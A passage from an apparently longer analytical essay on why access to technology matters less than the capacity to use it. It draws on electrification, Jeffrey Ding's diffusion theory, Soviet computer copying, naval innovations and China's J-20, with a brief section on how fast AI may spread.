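A translated manual was useful only to someone who could act on it. Juhász and colleagues cite Serguey Braguinsky's finding that, in the 1890s, Japanese cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer mixed their cotton differently, were more productive and earned higher returns. Their competitors could buy the same books and machines. The Japanese government seems to have understood early that books and machines were not enough. One of its purchasing agents had advised bringing back from abroad not only "a dead machine" but "a live machine", meaning an instructor.

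China's stock of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, under a programme that resembled Japan's. Yet income per head in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, and sustained faster growth began only after 1976. Juhász and colleagues attribute this to the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's disastrous political campaigns, and conclude that technical knowledge in a country's own language is necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient. The Chinese case supports the claim that such knowledge is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary rests mainly on Japan, where the books, schools and foreign instructors all arrived within about twenty years of one another.

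## Electrification, Soviet industry and the use of general-purpose technologies

A mill owner bought a spinning frame from Platt to spin yarn, but someone who bought an electric motor in 1890 could use it to drive a loom, a lathe or a lift, and had to work out how to arrange the factory around it. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that many sectors can use but that needs complementary changes before it brings much benefit. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) lists three features of these technologies: they keep improving, they spread widely, and much of their benefit comes from changes in the technologies around them. Spreading widely means having many uses as well as many users. Screws are not a general-purpose technology because, although almost every industry uses them, they only fasten things together.

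### Why electricity took forty years to pay off

In the 1980s American firms bought more and more computers while productivity growth fell to historic lows. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, thought electricity had once looked just as disappointing. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), he compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current, and urged economists to take a longer view.

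Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet by 1900 only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's figures in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) estimates that steam still supplied about 80 per cent. Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and supplied 78 per cent of the power in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

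In steam-powered factories, one huge engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors around it, as History News Network explains in an account of David's work. Replacing the engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else saved little energy. A common next step was "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. Many firms did not switch to "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor, until the 1920s.

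David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that unit drive removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could have lighter walls and a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, which cut down on carrying materials back and forth. They could also stop one department for repairs without shutting down the rest.

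A made-up example shows why the redesign mattered more than the motor. Suppose power makes up 5 per cent of a factory's costs. If an electric motor cuts the power bill by a fifth, total costs fall by 1 per cent. If a new layout then lets the same building, machines and workers produce 25 per cent more, the cost of those inputs per unit of output falls by a fifth.

Limited access caused part of the delay. Cheap power from large central stations became widely available only after about 1914–17, and before then many factories generated their own. But David and Wright attributed much of the delay to existing factories. Plants built for steam were often still in good order, and it did not pay to replace them. Conditions in the 1920s favoured investment in new plants, which gave owners a chance to electrify. Countries with fewer old factories could move faster, and Japan's age of steam was much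 shorter than that of the United States or Britain.

In the roughly thirty years before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster, so factories gained more efficiency in those ten years than in the previous thirty. Efficiency growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The capital needed per unit of output fell in fifteen of seventeen groups, and it fell more where electrification had gone further.

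Changes in the labour market contributed to the gains alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices in about a decade. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright think electrification and these labour market changes reinforced each other, because a fast, tightly connected factory depended on reliable workers.

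Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. But manufacturing efficiency, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew much less than in the United States.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the First World War | 0.7% a year (1889–1909) | 0.6% a year (1873–1913) |
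| 1920s and 1930s | 5.3% a year (1919–29), then 2% (1929–37) | 1.9% a year (1924–37) |

British industry was also coping with lost export markets and an overvalued pound, which complicates the comparison, but David and Wright suspect that schooling was part of the difference. American high schools were turning out large numbers of graduates, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them. Employers valued the high school graduates because they could read, calculate and keep learning new routines, even though the schools had not taught them to run electrified machinery.

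### Jeffrey Ding's theory of economic leadership

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, bases a theory of great-power competition on this kind of history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. He rejects the "leading sectors" view, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's version of that view, in which great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

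In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding told Schneider and Hauser (2023) that iron machinery, which spread more slowly but through the whole British economy, did more than cotton mills to put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands. He thinks historians have paid too much attention to the mills. Besides James Watt, Britain had many machinists and mechanics who could put the new machines to work in other industries. Some of them learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures.

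For the second industrial revolution, roughly 1870 to 1914, Ding mainly compares the United States and Germany. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, although Germany had the more celebrated scientists and led the world in advanced chemicals, which on the leading-sectors view should have made it Britain's successor. Ding credits interchangeable manufacturing, the use of machine tools to make parts so alike that any of them fits any copy of the product. The method spread among makers of sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods.

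America's land-grant universities, which the government had endowed with public land, helped the technology spread by building up practical mechanical engineering across the country, well beyond the elite institutions. Engineers, entrepreneurs and the leading research centres also had closer ties than in rival countries. Ding calls this kind of education and training "skill infrastructure". It widens the pool of people who can apply a technology competently, which a handful of excellent laboratories cannot do.

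The comparison has few cases, and the United States differed from its rivals in other ways that could have raised productivity, such as its firms' long experience of adapting to high wages. The argument is also in some tension with David and Wright, who emphasise general schooling more than engineering. The two accounts are compatible if a factory needs engineers to redesign it and adaptable workers to run it afterwards, but they imply different priorities for a government with a limited education budget.

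In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy think tank, Ding said he was asking how the technology of the time could have given Britain its lead, if technology drove its rise. He said he was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

### Soviet research and Soviet factories

Russia had a problem of this kind before the Soviet period. In 1904 its military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but it could not follow up on this early success because Russia had so little electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per head as Britain had in 1910.

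After 1945 the Soviet Union became a leader in research. It launched the first satellite in 1957, and by 1970 it was spending a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. But its productivity growth was slowing by the 1970s, even though many observers had expected it to overtake the West in technology.

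Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit", a strong ability to innovate combined with a weak ability to spread the results. His *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) cites a comparison of several countries across nine areas of technology, in which the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them throughout its economy. In 1969 the CIA concluded that in every major branch of Soviet industry, the technology in everyday use was, on average, behind that of the United States and Western Europe.

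This is good evidence that capacity was a bottleneck, because no foreign embargo could have kept Soviet factories from using Soviet inventions. Ding blames central planning. The state could concentrate scientists and money on a single goal, such as a satellite or a nuclear bomb, but it was much worse at getting thousands of enterprises to change how they worked.

### Copying IBM's computers under embargo

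The Soviet Union needed both computers and enterprises that could use them. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced electronics to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom. Soviet engineers had designed a respectable large computer, the BESM-6, but it had not put them ahead of the West, and they had no design suited to mass production.

In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy it in a project called Ryad. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), they hoped that using designs already proven in mass production would let them get 35,000 Ryad computers running across the bloc by 1980.

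Copying also promised access to software, because a Soviet machine that behaved exactly like a System/360 could run programs written for IBM's customers. The embargo could do little to stop engineers from taking a program apart and adapting it. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, researchers at the Soviet Academy of Sciences also found that programs for IBM's design took up only between a third and two thirds of the memory that similar programs needed on Soviet machines. Much of the argument among Soviet specialists was over whether they could build such a computer at all under the embargo.

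The date of the decision is uncertain. The official history gives December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior Academy official had leaked it at least five years earlier. The CIA also thought work on some models must have begun before 1969. This is probably right, because Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, describes engineers working in 1967 and 1968 on three models with target speeds of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second. Factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow made these models.

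The copying partly succeeded. The Soviet bloc designed and produced a family of compatible computers, the Ryad series. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, a survey published in the West in 1978, judged them backward but of considerable technological, political and economic importance. The largest planned Ryad could perform 1.5 million operations a second, according to Time magazine, while the American Cyber 76 could perform up to 12 million. By then, the System/360 design that the Ryad machines copied was old.

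Production also seems to have fallen short. *RYAD*, an internet forum post and so a weak source, reports that a little over 15,000 machines were installed. It also says that few were fully compatible with IBM's, that they had a reputation for breaking down, and that features such as time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, arrived years late.

Both obstacles seem to have held the project back. According to an American intelligence report in the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union had obtained much Western equipment for making integrated circuits despite CoCom's rules. The United States, France, Britain and Japan had also supplied machinery for making key Ryad components. Even so, according to the report, further Western help would be critical to how fast the Soviet Union could mass-produce reliable machines. Access therefore still limited production, though a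 country with more capacity to make its own components would have needed less help.

More computers would not necessarily have solved the problem of using them. Time noted that Aeroflot, the Soviet airline and the world's largest, had still not computerised its domestic reservations. Copying also hurt capacity, because Soviet designers had to give up original work to keep up with a design that IBM kept changing. This carried some risk of the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described.

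### Objections to Ding

Defenders of the leading-sectors view can reasonably reply that a country that invents a technology employs the people who understand it best, and can use early monopoly profits to stay ahead. Ding accepts part of this argument. He has written that pioneers start with an advantage in adoption, and that foreign inventions are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed them. If the same countries usually lead in both invention and adoption, it is hard to tell which made them powerful.

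Ding's best answer is Japan, whose companies took the lead in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but its productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japan trained too few software engineers at too few universities, so computers spread less widely there. He accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part.

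In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a round table on the book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang offers the simpler explanation that Japan had far fewer people than the United States and was never likely to match the size of its economy. He also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its total output reached 71 per cent of the American level and its output per head about 85 per cent. That is a fair answer to the claim that Japan was too small to compete, but it doesn't show that computers, rather than failed reforms, explain why Japan didn't catch up.

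Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen's more basic objection is that Ding does not specify in advance which training institutions count as effective, so he risks calling them effective just because the technology spread. Ding conceded that he had not set out the precise arrangements, but pointed out that they had changed from evening lectures in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third, while their purpose stayed the same. Without criteria set in advance, the theory is hard to test on a current case, where nobody yet knows the outcome.

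Drezner adds that the theory is little help to a government that cannot tell which new technology will become general-purpose. Ding cites work by Sergio Petralia, who estimates how general a technology is by counting the different classes of patent that use its vocabulary. Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics. Ding agrees that politics deserves more study and suggests that governments neglect diffusion partly because its benefits are spread thinly across the economy, while support for a leading sector goes to a smaller group with more reason to lobby for it.

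### How quickly firms and countries put AI to use

Most countries cannot train a frontier model, but using one requires much less. A customer mainly needs money, an internet connection, and permission from both the supplier and the local government. A hospital or factory that has all of these still has to work out what to do with the model.

Ding argues that China has a diffusion deficit like the Soviet one. In 2024 he reported that China ranked 83rd on the International Telecommunication Union's index of digital development, 67 places below the United States. The index combines access to digital technology with its use, so the ranking alone cannot show which was lacking. His other evidence points more towards capacity. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software, even though mobile payments had spread widely among consumers. This spread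 suggests that phones and connections were probably not the main problem.

For AI, Ding measured countries' capacity to train ordinary engineers by counting universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. For 2020–21, the United States had 159 and China had 29. The measure is odd for his purpose because publishing at such conferences is a sign of research strength, which he argues elsewhere is a poor guide to adoption. The figures also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of either country's position in 2026.

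Counting the firms that use AI can hide large differences in how much they benefit from it. A factory with group drive in 1915 had electric motors, but most of the benefit was still to come. Similarly, a survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI will count a company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Differences in price or connectivity can explain why some firms don't use AI, but not why two firms with the same subscription get very different results.

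Ding proposes widening access by helping smaller universities and businesses get computing power. He would also build capacity by expanding community college programmes that train people to adapt existing models to particular industries. Other scholars favour vouchers that encourage small companies to learn new techniques from leading ones.

Observers disagree about whether AI will take as long to spread as electricity did. Ding told Jordan Schneider and Hauser in an interview that such technologies had often needed four or five decades to have their full effect. Schneider suggested that AI could move faster, since the American economy is already integrated, venture capital is plentiful and the potential gains are obvious. AI could also spread faster because a model can write the software, instructions and training material that a firm needs to adopt it, whereas a motor could not draw up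 plans for a new factory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might in this way become the main driver of its own diffusion.

How much this would help depends on what causes the delay. Let $T_0$ be the number of years that diffusion would otherwise take, $s$ the share of that time spent on work that AI can help with, and $k$ how many times faster AI makes that work. If the rest of the delay stays the same, diffusion takes

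$$T = T_0\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

With $T_0$ at 40 years, $s$ at one half and $k$ at 10, diffusion takes 22 years. Making AI infinitely fast would shorten this only to 20 years. If AI could instead help with nine tenths of the work, with $k$ still at 10, diffusion would take under 8 years.

The history of electricity supports a low value for $s$, since much of the delay came from waiting until old factories were worth replacing. AI can avoid some of this delay because it can run on computers and networks that firms already have. Laws, contracts and the interests of people whose jobs are at stake are harder to change. Schneider himself worried that very rapid change could provoke a political reaction that blocked it. David and Wright warned in 1999 against predicting the future of computers from the curve for electricity, because the speed of diffusion depends on policies and private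 decisions not yet made. For the same reason, the history of electricity does not show that AI must take forty years to spread.

AI researchers have tended to expect a long delay between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey whose median dates for the two were 2047 and 2116. A year earlier the dates had been 2060 and 2164, so the expected gap had shrunk from 104 years to 69. Even 69 years is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will help with its own adoption, since a machine better than people at every task would also be better at reorganising a firm. The respondents may have expected law, politics and public reluctance to hold automation back for decades. They may also have answered the two questions without comparing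 them, as changes in wording alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

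## Battleships, aircraft carriers and stealth fighters

Falling behind rivals is more serious for a navy, which can lose a war, than it was for a factory that electrified late and lost some profit. Armed forces have differed greatly in how much they gained from the same inventions, although Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, expected this competition to make the major powers' weapons look much alike. Larsen (2018), in *Power and Arms*, gives the example of the French navy, which between 1850 and 1880 was the first to develop shell guns and to deploy a steam-powered warship, an ironclad, a mechanically powered submarine and a steel-hulled warship. It gained little from any of them because internal disputes kept it from building them into its strategy.

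### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state can adopt a military innovation only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate. He uses "innovation" to mean a new way of fighting, so buying the hardware is only part of adopting one.

Horowitz calls the first requirement financial intensity. It depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Armed forces can experiment freely with cheap equipment, but hardly at all with a B-2 bomber costing one to two billion dollars. Commercial technology spreads faster because businesses have their own reasons to develop it. Nineteenth-century merchants wanted railways to move goods, so no army could keep the military benefits of railways to itself for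 long.

The second requirement is organisational capital, roughly an organisation's accumulated ability to change. Larsen describes three indicators that Horowitz uses because nobody can observe this capital directly. The first is how narrowly the organisation defines its critical task, which researchers judge from its plans and statements. A navy will resist a weapon that makes guns less important if it thinks its job is to win gun battles, but may welcome the weapon if it thinks its job is to control the sea. The second indicator is how much the organisation spends on experiments. The third is its age, because the economist Mancur Olson had argued that groups within an old organisation become good at defending their share of the budget.

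Money is largely a matter of access here and organisational capital is a form of capacity. The theory's predictions depend on how much of each an innovation demands:

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly, so being first brings little lasting advantage | Newer, more flexible actors adopt it and older ones struggle |
| **High cost** | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead of poor ones | Very few adopt it, and most others look for an alternative |

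A state that cannot adopt an innovation may ally with one that has, become neutral, or look for a cheap counter. A serious threat makes it decide faster but may not lead it to adopt. Horowitz thinks great powers make the worst mistakes when they can afford to attempt adoption but are too resistant to change to succeed, especially if their leaders cannot accept losing great-power status.

### The all-big-gun battleship

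In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, which had steam turbines and a main armament of only large guns. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made every existing one obsolete, including Britain's own.

Ships like this were very expensive, but they suited the navies that already existed. Gunnery officers had to learn more mathematics, and sailors had to look after engines instead of sails, but the fleet kept the same purpose and the same kind of commander. The theory therefore predicts that rich naval powers would adopt the new battleship fairly quickly, and they did. Germany had its first in 1909 and the United States in 1910. Japan's navy was mostly British-built in 1905, but by 1912–13 it had two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Brazil, which could not build a dreadnought, bought two from British yards and had both by the end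 of 1910.

According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz also explains that Germany gained on Britain because Britain had a huge fleet of older battleships to replace or abandon, while Germany had less to give up.

Rich countries' purchases of expensive ships are a weak test of the theory. The submarine is a better one, because it cost far less than a battleship but threatened the navy's idea of its job. Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the Dreadnought, also wanted Britain to rely on torpedo craft and submarines for defence. Larsen attributes his failure to bring this about partly to the size of the change, which went against centuries of belief that big ships with guns decided naval wars. The Royal Navy adopted the expensive innovation and resisted the cheaper one, as the theory predicts, though the evidence comes from only one navy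 and one admiral.

### The aircraft carrier

The Royal Navy also invented the aircraft carrier, in 1918. It had the world's best battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot targets for its battleships. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) contrasts this with Japan and the United States, which came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. Both had their first carriers by 1922. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton*, aircraft from Japan's converted ship Wakamiya had already carried out the first air attack from the sea in September 1914.

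A navy that wanted to fight with aircraft carriers had to train pilots and deck crews, write new doctrine and give aviators a route to high command. It also had to persuade admirals who had spent their careers on battleships that those ships no longer mattered most. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* notes that the three navies had similar opportunities in aviation technology, but that the Royal Navy struggled to adapt its command structure and doctrine. Britain had made this harder in 1918 by putting its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force. Since access was similar and results differed, capacity was probably the bottleneck.

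After 1945, aircraft carriers spread much further than the ability to fight with them. Several navies bought second-hand British carriers, but few could operate them as the Americans did. Launching and recovering aircraft while running the ship and coordinating with the rest of the fleet is very difficult. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 Horowitz judged that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent. Most countries formed alliances with the United States, stopped competing, or chose a counter, usually submarines and anti-ship missiles.

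The theory correctly predicts that few navies would adopt carriers and many would look for alternatives. But a navy's age poorly explains whether it succeeded. The United States Navy succeeded even though it was more than a century old in 1918, while the Soviet navy, which dated only from the revolution, did not. Attachment to the battleship better explains Britain's difficulties, but historians who judge how attached a navy was already know what happened to it. Horowitz acknowledges a similar risk of circularity in arguments about military culture, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation could adopt a technology until it has tried.

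### Is an old organisation a rigid one?

The dispute over age has focused mostly on terrorist groups, because there are enough of them for statistical analysis. Suicide bombing costs little, but Horowitz argues that it requires major organisational change, partly because a group loses members and their expertise with each attack. Older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt suicide bombing, but al-Qaeda did. In data on 233 groups, Horowitz found that younger ones were more likely to adopt it.

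Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, objected to how Horowitz measured the age of groups. He had subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old if it was founded in 1983, but one year old if it was founded in 2005. Of the 41 groups that used suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have adopted the tactic because it was famous by then, or even formed with it in mind, rather than because they were flexible.

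Andrea and Mauro Gilli thought size was a better measure than age, because Clayton Christensen's research on business innovation, which Horowitz cites, is more about the troubles of large firms than of old ones. They also objected that Horowitz treated every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to, when some may not have wanted to. To allow for this, they added a measure of how many armoured vehicles a group's enemy had, reasoning that well-protected targets make suicide attacks more attractive. With that measure included, organisational rigidity had no significant effect in seven of nine statistical models.

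Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles have little to do with them. This is a reasonable criticism of their measure. He also said that he had drawn on a wider literature than Christensen, and that his main prediction concerned whether a group was founded before or after 1981, the year he gives for the tactic's debut. Relying on the founding date makes the theory harder to test, because groups founded after 1981 also had more chances to see others use suicide bombing and copy them.

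The Gillis accepted that organisation matters, and had found that it slowed the spread of military drones. They objected to inferring an organisation's rigidity from its age. The problem of willingness applies to navies too, because a country with no distant interests to defend has little use for a carrier, however flexible its admirals are.

### How Germany matched the Dreadnought

According to adoption-capacity theory, getting the hardware is mainly a matter of money. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this used to be roughly true but no longer is. They say weapons have become so complex since the late nineteenth century that a latecomer now gets little of the advantage Gerschenkron described. They compare Germany's response to the Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. A stealth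 aircraft's shape and coatings reflect very little radar back to the enemy.

Germany seemed an unlikely imitator in 1906. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience building advanced ones. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, feared that the cost of bigger ships would lose him political support. His navy knew about the all-big-gun idea from 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, and he obstructed German research on turbines.

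German industry caught up anyway. By 1910–11 even firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some of them better than British ones. Krupp, the steel and arms company, made six-inch armour about as effective as eight inches of a leading British make. The chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. In the navy's tests, its new rangefinding equipment performed about as well as the best British model.

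At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British ships scored 117 hits, or 2.45 per cent of the shells they fired, and German ships scored 83, or 2.3 per cent. Gilli and Gilli take the similar rates as a sign that the two fleets' technology was about equal. Hit rates also depend on training, visibility and luck, so the factory and test results are better evidence.

### China and the F-22

China had far more access to its rival's technology. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace organisations, and it obtained the remains of an F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. Israel helped it with radar and fire control, Russia licensed it to build the Su-27 fighter, and Western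 aerospace companies operated in China.

Some of the science had already been published. A Soviet physicist explained in a 1962 journal article how to reduce radar reflections, as the Gillis point out in the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), their reply to a critic in The Diplomat.

China began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. It is uncertain how much the J-20 owes to stolen designs. Su Bin admitted to playing an important role in a conspiracy to steal American military aircraft data. The National Interest's *Stolen Secrets* argues that changes in the J-20's design show the results of the theft, but says that people in the Pentagon and the aviation industry still dispute this.

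Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 as of 2019. Its sides and rear reflected too much radar, and it had canards, small wings near the nose that help with stability but can make an aircraft easier to detect. The Gillis suggest that China may have needed canards because its flight-control software was not good enough to keep the aircraft stable without them.

Engines were the most obvious weakness. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, yet the engine it was developing for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. In 2018, engineers reportedly still did not know the main cause of its problems. The J-20 flew with weaker engines in the meantime. At China's main air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines.

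Chinese factories had trouble with older fighters too. At one point the Chinese engines in the J-11, a version of the Su-27, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with 400 for the original. The J-15, a copy of a Russian carrier fighter more than thirty years old, could take off from a Chinese carrier's ramp only with half its fuel or a reduced load of missiles.

The evidence on the J-20's software is thinner. Gilli and Gilli relied on Chinese media reports of flight control problems, and reasoned that a country struggling with flight control was unlikely to have mastered the harder software that combines data from many sensors. Their guess about this secret system is plausible but could easily be wrong, since China has many more software engineers than engine designers.

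### Why the blueprints were not enough

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component may interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 45,000 with 300 components to about 45 billion with 300,000. The components in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers still have to find the pairs that do interact.

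More parts also leave less room for error in each. Suppose that each of $n$ parts has a probability $d$ of being defective, and that any defect grounds the aircraft. The chance that everything works is

$$P = (1-d)^n$$

If one part in 10,000 is defective, an aircraft that needs all 300 of its parts has a 97 per cent chance of working, while one that needs all 300,000 has almost no chance. To raise that chance to 97 per cent, the manufacturer would have to cut defects to one part in ten million. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because real aircraft have backups and can fly with minor faults. Still, a manufacturer whose parts were good enough for a simple aircraft may be unable to build a complex one.

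Stealth makes small errors more serious. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's low visibility to radar. An error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a jet engine. Software adds further difficulties, because nobody can work out how a program behaves by looking at the machine it controls. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million, and the later F-35 had 5.6 million.

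Solving one engineering problem can create another, and systems integration is the skill of making everything work together. The F-117's faceted shape, for example, scattered radar well but was aerodynamically so poor that the renowned aircraft designer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson thought the plane would never fly. It flew only because software corrected its course many times a second, drawing on more than twenty years of work on computer-assisted flight. A rival with a drawing of the F-117's exterior would have had its shape but not the software needed to fly it.

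Much of this skill is tacit, and in modern weapons it is spread across whole organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. An engineer who changes sides can bring only a small part of what the team knew. Blueprints record the designers' choices but usually leave out the alternatives that failed and why they failed.

Gilli and Gilli also argue that the capacity needed has become more specialised. Krupp could use its general knowledge of steel for battleship armour, and carmakers in the First World War could switch to aircraft engines, but civilian factories today have little reason to learn how to make a radar-absorbing skin. Japan led the world in many high technologies in the 1980s and had decades of experience building weapons with the United States, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice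 as much. Because Japan had permission to use the American design, its case is stronger evidence than China's that access alone does not enable a country to make a good fighter cheaply.

Some of what the Gillis count as absorptive capacity is access to tools. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to copy them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied better equipment in breach of the CoCom embargo, and American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. If they were right, export controls had been keeping the Soviet Union from using knowledge it already had.

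### Objections to the comparison

Robert Farley, an American scholar of military technology, argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that the two cases are too different for a good comparison. The Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required cutting-edge research. Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley thought precision-guided weapons, which also combine existing technologies, would be a better modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those more easily than stealth.

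In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), the Gillis answered that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and used new turbines and fire-control equipment, whereas the F-22 improved on earlier stealth aircraft and engines. They accepted that some types of innovation are harder to copy than others, but held that the growth in complexity over a century matters more. One case from each period is not enough to separate the effect of the type of innovation from the effect of growing complexity. A better test would compare an easy-to-copy and a hard-to-copy innovation in both periods.

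Part of the difference in speed may also reflect how far behind each country began. Germany in 1906 had world-class steel and chemical companies and had already built battleships, while China in the 1990s was a poor country whose experience of making combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China's economy and military budget grew much faster afterwards, but spending in 2010 could not make up for experience the country had not gained in the 1980s.

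The choice of starting dates also makes the contrast look larger. Gilli and Gilli say Germany needed three to five years and China more than twenty, but they count Germany's years from about when the Dreadnought appeared and China's from the start of its own programme, several years before the F-22 entered service. China commissioned the J-20 twelve years after the F-22 entered service. That is still much slower than Germany, and Gilli and Gilli considered the J-20 a worse copy.

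The Gillis understate China's saving, too. They put it at 14 to 20 per cent, but the estimates they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 per cent. Even the larger figure is weak evidence that copying saved much, because Chinese wages are lower than American ones. The Gillis also cite an American estimate that restarting F-22 production a few years after it stopped would cost about $10 billion. Some of that would pay for tools and suppliers rather than lost knowledge, but it shows how quickly even the country that designed such an aircraft can lose the ability to build it.

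Gilli and Gilli had quoted Horowitz among scholars who thought military hardware fairly easy to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *International Security*, which had published the article, and the Gillis replied there (*Correspondence*, 2019). Horowitz's published view of stealth is close to theirs. In 2018 he gave it as an example of a technology that few countries can copy, because it is complex and expensive and has only military uses. His theory and theirs differ more over weapons that rely on commercial technology. Horowitz expects these to spread quickly, while the Gillis expect the difficulty of integrating the technology into a weapon to slow their spread.

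### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

China has since made progress on several of the problems the Gillis described. By 2021 it was displaying J-20s with improved Chinese engines, and in 2023 aviation observers reported that one had flown with two WS-15s, the more powerful engine originally intended for it. China unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024. A year later it commissioned the Fujian, a carrier that launches aircraft by catapult, which lets them take off with heavier loads than the ramps on its earlier carriers allow.

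In May 2025, Pakistan said its Chinese-built J-10C fighters had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later acknowledged some losses. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* opens with a Pakistani officer's boast about the battle and concludes that China has caught up with the West or even surpassed it. One air battle is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the J-10C is not a stealth aircraft and the result also depended on missiles, radar and tactics. But the battle does suggest that China's earlier trouble with non-stealth fighters was a poor guide to how good those fighters would become.

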